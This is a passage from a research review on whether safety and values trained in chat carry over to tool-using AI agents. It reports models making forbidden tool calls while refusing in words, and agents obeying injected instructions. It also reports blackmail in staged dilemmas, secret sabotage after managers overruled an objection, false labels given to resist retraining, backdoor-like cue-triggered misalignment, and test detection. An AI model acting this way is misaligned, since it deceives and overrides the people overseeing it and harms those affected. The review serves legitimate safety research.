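T = 1 and C = 0.

A gap occurs when the model's final text refuses the request and discloses no personal data (*T* = 1), but the model attempted a forbidden call (*C* = 0). Even with extra safety instructions in the system prompt, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the harmful runs with those instructions. Every model did it at least a few times.

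The 5% understates the problem because it includes many runs with no refusal, which couldn't have a gap. Among runs that ended in a refusal, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2, still with the extra safety instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended in a refusal (211 of 266), and Claude did so in 7%.

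In these runs, the model makes its tool calls before it writes the final text, so it may not be refusing a request while carrying it out. It might look up a patient's record, realise that it shouldn't share it, and then refuse. By definition, none of the 219 runs put the planted personal data in the final answer. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the call is itself the violation, because in a real system the query reaches the database as soon as it runs. That is clearly right for a call that exports a document or changes a password, but less convincing for a lookup whose result the user never sees. They also point out that 167 of the 219 runs had exactly one forbidden call, which they find hard to explain as exploration, but an agent that looked once and then refused would produce the same pattern.

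More worrying, most of the models seldom refused. Under ordinary instructions, five of the six made a forbidden call in 67% to 79% of harmful runs, and 42% to 57% of their runs ended with personal data in the answer. Claude made a forbidden call in only 20%, mainly because it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models made a forbidden call in 76% to 89%, and Claude was no longer an exception.

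The experiment in *Mind the GAP* can't quite establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety. Cartagena and Teixeira compared what each model wrote with the tool calls it made in the same agent run. They didn't give the models the same requests without tools, so their results don't show how many of those requests the models would have refused in chat.

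### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues made that comparison. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, so that each request appeared once in plain chat, once with tools, and once with tools and added pressure to comply. Half the requests were harmful, which gives 384 harmful groups. The main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests the model refused in chat but met with an unsafe call when it had tools) / (all requests the model refused in chat).

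The measure leaves out requests that the model answered in chat, so it doesn't rise or fall just because the model refuses more or less often in general.

Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). When it had tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe tool calls on about 150 of those 289 (51.9%). The other four models did so on 10% to 29% of the requests they had refused in chat.

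It is also useful to know how the models handled the requests they *didn't* refuse in chat, which the published rates are enough to work out. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 leaves 59 among the 95 requests that it had not refused, or 62%. The last column does the same for each model:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
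|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last two columns show that every model made unsafe calls less often on the requests it had refused in chat than on the others. The difference is large for Llama, but for Qwen and Command R7B it is small enough that it could be due to chance. This is what we'd expect if refusals partly carried over to tool use, but it doesn't prove that chat training caused the difference, since some requests may have been easier to recognise as harmful in both settings.

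Command R7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, so its low rate on harmful ones reflects a general tendency not to use tools and isn't evidence of caution.

Safety instructions in the system prompt helped every model, though unevenly. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut Gemma's conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

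The chat and tool prompts in this experiment differed in more than the presence of tools, because the tool prompts also named the tools to use. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these effects. They took the harmful requests from *AgentHarm* and put them to eight open-weight models under several conditions:

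- **Chat.** The models had no tools and refused between 73% and 99.8% of requests.
- **Agent instructions without tools.** Refusal rates hardly changed in most models.
- **Visible tools, with an instruction to answer in words.** Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 9 to 55 percentage points compared with chat.
- **Visible tools, with an instruction to act.** Refusal rates fell by 16 to 84 points compared with chat.

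So a good part of the drop in refusal rates appeared as soon as the tools were visible, before anyone told the model to use them. When Rodríguez and colleagues also removed the system prompt's general instruction to make tool calls, visible tools still lowered refusal rates in every model, by 6 to 39 points.

Two models that look about equally safe in chat can behave very differently with tools. In chat, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 99.8% of the requests and Qwen3-32B refused 96.8%. When told to act, gpt-oss-20b still refused 79%, but Qwen3-32B refused only 30%.

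Some of the measured drop may come from a difference in scoring. A language model judged the chat answers, while in the tool conditions software checked whether the model had called the relevant tools. *AgentHarm* tasks take several steps, and Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes refuse only after several calls. A model that ran one harmless search and then stopped might therefore count as complying. But this is unlikely to explain the whole 84-point drop.

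### Training on written refusals alone

All of these experiments compared how finished models behaved in different settings. To find out whether chat training affects tool calls, researchers need to change the training and then look at the calls.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open-weight models one tool, which fetched a web page. In the main experiment, each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page, and the models fetched it for 8% to 90% of the requests, depending on the model. In 33.6% of these calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so the mismatch between what models say and what they do appears here too.

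The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain written refusals, and 80 ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the 160 examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. Three models gave a clean result:

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 51% | −19.6 |
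| Hermes 3 8B | 85% | 30% | −54.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90% | 28% | −61.5 |

These three still used the tool on 95% to 99% of harmless requests, so they hadn't just stopped calling it. The other four models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its use of the tool on harmless requests also fell, to 81%. Two others stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and the fourth got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls.

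This is the most direct evidence on whether refusals carry over from chat to actions, and it shows that written refusals can affect what a model does. Training on eighty of them cut harmful tool calls by more than half in two models that had seen no examples of refusing to use a tool. But even the best of the three models made the call for more than a quarter of harmful requests, so this method is not reliable enough to control an agent.

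The exact sizes of the reductions are uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and a second run with a different random starting point could give different results. The tool also only read web pages, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model would treat a payment more or less cautiously than a page visit.

### When the tools only help the model see

A model can also become less likely to refuse when its tools have nothing to do with the harm. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with a picture. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. Any harm still came from the model's written answer, as in chat.

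The models failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often on average when they had tools. This failure rate rose for every model on each of three benchmarks. For the five commercial models, it rose from 22.1% to 26.3%. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6% to 16.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5%.

These effects are much smaller than those Rodríguez and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the models were newer and larger. The task probably also contributed, because the model still had to write the harmful answer, which chat training teaches it not to do. In the other experiments, the model could comply by filling in the fields of a command.

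Takehi and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the harmful request among the tool results. They found that models failed more often in runs with more tool calls, but this is weak evidence, since a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to keep zooming in. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6%. The content of the tool results seems to matter less. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate hardly changed.

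An increase of a few points also matters because these tools are ordinary. A chat product that zooms in on a photograph before answering is hardly an alarming agent, but its refusals may already be slightly less reliable than tests of the model without tools suggest.

### Harmless requests that go wrong

In all of these experiments, the user asked for something harmful. But an agent can also cause harm when the request is harmless, by following a hidden instruction or being careless.

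*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as agents in 120 simulated workplaces, where they did ordinary office work and came across hidden instructions that an attacker had planted in a file, an email or a web page. Over 2,520 runs, the attacker's rate of full success ranged from 40% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% against GPT-5.1. Sonnet never forwarded login credentials or destroyed anything, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

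The subtitle of *ClawSafety* contrasts safe language models with unsafe agents, but Wei and colleagues didn't test the models in chat for comparison. Their results show that agents are easy to mislead, not that safety habits learned in chat failed to carry over, because a chat model rarely has to decide whether to follow instructions in an email. They also report that changing only the software framework around Sonnet raised the attackers' success rate from 40% to 48.6%. The percentages for the second framework appear to come from just 72 cases, so that difference could easily be chance.

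*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is about carelessness. Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks that mostly involve legitimate but risky requests. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a number and overwrote the existing order. It should have asked for the dose. Refusing wouldn't have been ideal either, since the patient needed the drug.

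One grader scored all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested between 1.2 and 1.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 3. The GPT-5 family scored between 2.2 and 2.6. The open models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, so their developers' safety training evidently hadn't taught them this kind of care. Refusal training for chat would rarely teach it, because its examples are about recognising requests to turn down.

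Plaut then trained four of the open models on examples of safer agent behaviour, followed by a round of training for helpfulness. He wanted to know how much of the first round would survive the second:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help).

*S_safe* is the safety score after safety training alone, *S_help* the score after helpfulness training alone, and *S_both* the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. With invented scores of 2.4, 1.4 and 2.24, persistence would be (2.24 − 1.4) / (2.4 − 1.4), or 84%, which is also the average Plaut found.

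After the safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose. So training on agent tasks can teach restraint that chat training had left out, and the improvement can persist through later training. However, across all the versions Plaut trained, safer models were less helpful, even though the training data included examples of behaviour that was both safe and helpful. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the safety improvement persisted only because his helpfulness training was ineffective.

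### Do the results apply to current agents?

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old. The models that Nawal and colleagues trained have at most 12 billion parameters, and the largest model in Gupta and colleagues' study dates from 2024. Cartagena and Teixeira, Wei and colleagues, and Takehi and colleagues tested leading commercial models, but developers have since released newer ones. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, though current agents normally use it.

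Newer models may do better. The GPT-5 family scores well above OpenAI's older models on ToolEmu, where the older models scored 1.5 to 1.9. But Takehi and colleagues' results are too uneven to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve. Tools raised the failure rate by 8.4 points in Qwen3-VL and only 3.2 in Qwen3.5, but the increase grew from 2.7 points in Kimi K2.5 to 10.4 in Kimi K2.6, and it was nearly the same in two successive versions of Claude Opus.

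The tools were also simulated. In *Mind the GAP*, they returned everything in the database to anyone who asked, whereas a real hospital system would require a login and might reject the query. Gupta and colleagues recorded the model's tool calls without running them, so the model could not see a result and change course. Both simplifications probably make the agents look more dangerous than they would be in a well-run organisation. But a real agent works for much longer than one or two calls, and Takehi and colleagues' findings suggest that long tasks could weaken refusals further.

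The hardest problem is deciding which calls to forbid. In four of its six fields, *Mind the GAP* counted any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden, because the tool returned all its data regardless of the query. But a person in the same job might open a record to check whether a request was legitimate. On legitimate requests, the rules flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of runs by DeepSeek V3.2. This difficulty is a practical version of Li and Zhao's objection that the text of a command isn't enough to show whether it was authorised.

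For these reasons, the absolute rates are shaky. Comparisons that apply the same rules to the same model are more reliable, such as rates of harmful calls before and after training, or with and without safety instructions. They show that written refusals can influence tool calls and that safety instructions reduce unsafe calls, but that neither is enough to prevent them.

### More agent training, or less chat training?

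Refusals learned in chat carry over only partly to tool use, which is a strong reason to train models on tool use directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that alignment training has the same weakness as safety questionnaires, because both rely on situations unlike the ones an agent meets. They acknowledge that it is still an open empirical question whether behaviour in one setting generalises to the other. The experiments suggest that it generalises somewhat, but by an amount nobody can predict from a model's chat results. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will make a harmful payment has to test it with a payment tool, and if it does badly, the obvious remedy is to train it on such cases.

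Limits outside the model are also needed. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under ordinary instructions, it reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the user by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not deter the models, which attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. Such software is still worth having, but it protects only against calls that someone thought to forbid.

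This doesn't mean developers should drop chat training. The best argument for dropping it is that it may damage agents and give their users false confidence, and there is some evidence for both. Three of the seven models in Nawal and colleagues' experiment became nearly useless with tools after a little refusal training, which resembles the damage Li and Zhao found from injection defences. And a developer who saw Qwen3-32B refuse 97% of harmful requests in chat could easily believe it was safe to connect to a bank account.

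But the same experiment suggests that models without training in written refusals would make more harmful tool calls. Damage to tool use is a reason to train more carefully, for example by mixing in examples of legitimate tool use and checking afterwards that the model can still do its job. Developers can avoid false confidence by testing agents on tasks that require them to act.

An agent can also do harm through the text it writes, without calling a tool. In Nawal and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, which made it look like the safest of the seven models. But it answered most of the other requests from its own knowledge. Overall, 67% of the harmful requests led to a harmful answer, including 8% that did so through the tool. Training this model only to make fewer harmful calls would have left most of its harmful answers in place.

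Training on tool use might eventually make separate chat training unnecessary, if a model that learned not to carry out a fraud also stopped explaining how to commit one. None of these experiments tested whether refusals learned in tool use carry over to chat. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing three kinds of training at equal cost: written refusals only, tool decisions only, and both. Until someone does, dropping chat training would mean giving up a known benefit on the untested assumption that tool training can replace it.

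The evidence supports putting most of the additional effort into agents. Seven of the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested already refused at least 89% of harmful requests in chat, so more of the same training could raise those rates by at most 11 points. When given tools and told to act, the same seven models refused between 10% and 79%.

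## Do values trained in conversation carry over to agents?

Refusing harmful requests is a narrow habit, and models keep only part of it when they get tools. Some developers hope that conversation can also teach a general character that guides everything a model does, including honesty, concern for other people and respect for human oversight. If that works, chat training could help even when there is no harmful request to refuse, as when the Lisbon agent finds a second card saved in the browser.

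### Where Claude 4's chat training fell short

Researchers often study this with fictional scenarios in which an agent can protect itself or reach its goal only by doing something clearly wrong. In the best-known one, from 2025, an agent that handles a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed the employee, although nobody had asked them to do anything harmful.

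Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, try to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tool calls. That was enough when people mostly used Claude for chat, but not for agents.

The researchers considered three possible causes of the bad behaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other abilities might have encouraged it. The third possibility was that the safety training left a gap, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its first stage of training, on text that includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. They think this gap is the main cause. One reason is that further training made the models behave better, which would be odd if that training were the source of the problem. Another is that Claude Sonnet 4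 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI.

Anthropic reports that safety training in chat did not carry over well enough to agents, but in the same research it found a kind of chat training that did.

### Learning from giving advice

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct in three staged dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on similar dilemmas, generating a large number and keeping about 10,000 in which the agent behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

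Such examples may teach little because they leave out the reasons. An agent that never considers sabotage looks the same as one that considers it and decides it would be wrong. The researchers therefore produced new examples with additional instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. The answers now discussed the ethics of the situation more openly, and the best set cut misconduct to about 3%. (The model's private step-by-step reasoning was off throughout, so this means explanations written for the user.)

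The most surprising result came from conversations in which the *user* faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model gives thoughtful advice but takes no action itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
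| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice set matched the best result from a test-like set 28 times larger. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting misconduct rate as zero, but the follow-up experiments imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a broader range of behavior. The audit result matters more than the difference between zero and 1%, because a model can learn to pass a particular test without improving elsewhere. For example, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus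 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

The effect of training a model on conversations about ethics on its behavior as an agent depends on how the answers are written. In one experiment, Claude wrote a question, improved it, and drafted an answer, under an instruction to respect Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Claude then reread the conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Misconduct was 2% when the researchers left out improving the questions, which is within the margin of error of the full method, and 19% when they left out rewriting the answers.

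That is barely better than the 22% for a model with no extra training. Conversations about the right subject, with answers that were probably quite decent, did almost nothing. Nearly all of the benefit came from the quality of the final answers. The rewriting could have added clearer reasons, sounder judgement or just closer agreement with the constitution, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. It does help explain how Claude 4 could still blackmail people after so much chat training.

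Anthropic also found an easy way to improve ordinary refusal training. The researchers took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful and a human was always present, but the model's behaviour in staged dilemmas still improved faster during training. The effect was small, and the tools may not account for all of it, because the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time. But the result makes sense given Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that models refuse less when tools are merely present. Training a model to refuse when it has tools should make it less likely to behave differently because of them.

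### Explaining the values before showing them

If reasons matter so much, a developer could teach them before training the model on conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by adding a stage between the first training on text and the training on conversations. In this stage, the model reads thousands of artificial documents that discuss its "spec", the document describing how it should behave.

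In a toy experiment with this extra stage, researchers trained two copies of a small model on different documents, then on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations were the same, the explanations determined what each copy learned from them.

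The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation and taught it to two open-weight models, followed by training on simple conversations of one question and one answer. These are the misconduct rates in staged dilemmas with an email agent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
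| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. That is a good argument for keeping chat training, since a developer who relied on documents alone would lose most of the benefit. But the advantage of the documents shrank as the researchers added more conversations with reasoning, and for Qwen3 it eventually disappeared. The test was also closer to the training than it seems. The conversations involved no tools, but the spec explained at length why an AI shouldn't do wrong to avoid being replaced, which is the temptation in the test.

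Kutasov and colleagues got a similar but weaker result with Claude. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, though the researchers tested this only with training aimed at harmlessness. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks by any means might weaken the improvement more.

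### OpenAI's training in good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked more generally whether rewarding good behaviour in everyday conversations can improve a model on unrelated tests. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks, and generated conversations in twelve fields that call for these traits. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before important visitors arrive, but most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good answer looks for a way to avoid updating the whole fleet. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, and the model earns a reward for meeting them.

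These conversations made up 5% of the training, and OpenAI's usual mix made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on the usual mix alone, with the same amount of computing. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its results were statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

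The model scored better on a test of deceptive tool use, although the researchers hadn't trained it to behave well with tools. It also refused 16.1 percentage points more often, so part of the gain may come from the extra refusals. But the score still rose by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1 in cases where neither model refused, so the model seems to have become more honest when it acted as well as more reluctant to act.

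In their clearest test of carry-over, the researchers used only conversations about health for training. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, though the model evidently still cheated a lot.

Another experiment kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the good traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did when the researchers rewarded those traits. Anthropic's rewriting experiment had a similar result, so two companies using different methods have found that training a model on morally interesting conversations achieves little by itself. The improvement depended on what they rewarded or demonstrated in those conversations.

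The new training raised the refusal rate in representative everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals are still rare, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would turn away many more people.

### When bad behaviour spreads, and hides

The effects of a little bad training can also spread widely. In 2025 a group led by Jan Betley trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was unsafe. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers had discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment.

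This result is disturbing, but it supports the idea of a general character, because narrow training on code changed how the model behaved towards people. The carry-over went from a technical task to conversation, the opposite of the direction developers want. Training that accidentally rewards an agent for cheating at programming could damage the values it learned in chat.

Training a model in OpenAI's beneficial traits may offer some protection against later harmful training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, scores on general alignment questions fell by 0.46 for the comparison model and 0.07 for the model with the traits. But the comparison model in this experiment hadn't been through the reinforcement-learning stage, so reinforcement learning without the traits might have protected it just as well.

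A natural fix is to add good conversations, either mixed in with the bad examples or afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code (20% of examples) and normal, helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions, which had nothing to do with programming, less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, the rate on the same questions was 22.3%.

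Other cues can have the same effect. Models trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes seemed well behaved until a prompt mentioned the sea. One gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

In the most relevant experiment, models were trained first on insecure code and then on good conversations. Even after 10,000 of these conversations, models that did well on the standard questions could still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from programming. An agent's input is full of such cues, including tool definitions, file names and program output. If a model picked up bad habits while learning to program, conversations might not reveal them.

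These experiments used deliberately harmful data, which a careful developer would try to keep out. But even a small amount may do harm, since models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when told to format their answers as Python. The added conversations lowered the rate of misbehaviour somewhat, even when a cue was present. The main danger is that a developer will test the model in chat, find nothing wrong and assume that the problem has gone.

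Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits. This suggests that training against specific tests can sometimes generalise, perhaps because each method had to improve several benchmarks at once.

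### New failures in the summer of 2026

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every model since Claude Opus 4.5, and none of those models misbehaved in the company's tests based on the original dilemmas. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for different dilemmas, using models from six companies.

In one scenario, an agent helps to run an AI laboratory's experiments and has objected to one of them on ethical grounds. Its managers have heard the objection and decided to go ahead. The agent may still decline to take part, but it shouldn't secretly wreck the experiment. In another scenario, an agent works for the founder of a failing company who has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it from investors. Here the agent should stop helping. Each model ran 20 times in each scenario:

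| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered but said so | Tampered with company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

A model can fail one scenario by being too independent and the other by being too obedient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the records but overrode its managers in more than half of its runs. Grok 4.3 did nearly the reverse. Claude Opus 4.7 did fairly well in both scenarios.

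Five Claude models with the newer training interfered without permission in 39 of 100 runs of the laboratory scenario. They never hid it, so the training may well have made them honest, but it hadn't reliably taught them to accept a decision they disagreed with. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models. Twenty runs per model are also too few to rank the models.

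The most instructive failure involved a value that carried over too strongly. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction to help with mass surveillance or with an experiment meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Mythos Preview learned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

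Both models gave false answers, apparently to protect behaviour they had learned to regard as right. A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the false answers, and so did an option to decline the task. But even with that option, Claude models gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases when the label threatened the refusals. Models from other companies did this much less, though the comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers had picked transcripts about things Claude tends to care about.

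So values trained in chat can carry over to a model's other work without making that work safe. Someone who wants a model to care about surveillance must also teach it what it may do about surveillance, and a conversation where the right answer is to refuse gives it little practice at that. A similar problem may have contributed to the real break-ins of 2026, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

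### Character, old stories or recognising a test?

One popular explanation for the successes is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text, and later training selects the assistant from among them. Rewarding honesty about medicine would then make the assistant more honest about everything, and training it to write insecure code would make it a worse character overall. This also explains why fiction about kind AIs could help.

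But the character seems only loosely consistent. Before their training experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether OpenAI models that do well on one alignment evaluation also do well on others. The average correlation was 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. This suggests that good behavior is partly general, but a good result on one test is a poor guide to results on another. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". We would expect one settled character to answer both questions the same way.

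The idea that models fall back on their early training fits the failures better, and it doesn't rule out that they also learn a character. Chat training may give the model a good character that appears only in situations resembling the training. Elsewhere, the model would behave like the AIs in old stories, or like the writer of insecure code if the situation resembles that. If this is right, the variety of the training should matter more than the quantity, as the unused tools and the advice to users suggest, and the model could still behave badly in an unfamiliar situation.

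The models may instead have learned to detect tests. According to a talk on interpretability research, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on misalignment largely because it had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained this model on dilemmas like the test, so there is little reason to trust its near-zero blackmail rate.

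Reading what a model writes won't always reveal such suspicions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal states into ordinary language. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 using this tool found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The problem may be growing, since *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

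OpenAI's study allows a rough check. Sixteen of its 53 evaluations use material from real traffic, which is harder to mistake for a test. The model with the good traits did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. The average gain on the other 37 must therefore have been

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 points.

The gain persisted on realistic material but was less than a third as large. Test recognition could explain the difference, although the two sets also measure different things and may leave different amounts of room for improvement. Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs, compared with four of the other eight.

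Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues showed that carefully written conversations can change what an agent does in three staged dilemmas, but their weaker training sets did very little, so most training could still fail.

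The main positive results also come from developers testing their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the training data, the evaluations and the results to publish, and both benefit if people believe that their training works. Both reported awkward findings, such as the 19% without rewriting and the rise in refusals. But outsiders can't repeat the main experiments exactly, because neither company has released the models it trained or the full data. *Model Spec Midtraining* also came from Anthropic's research programme, but it is easier to check because Li and colleagues used open-weight models and published their code. Another laboratory could train the same models and test them on dilemmas that Anthropic didn't write.
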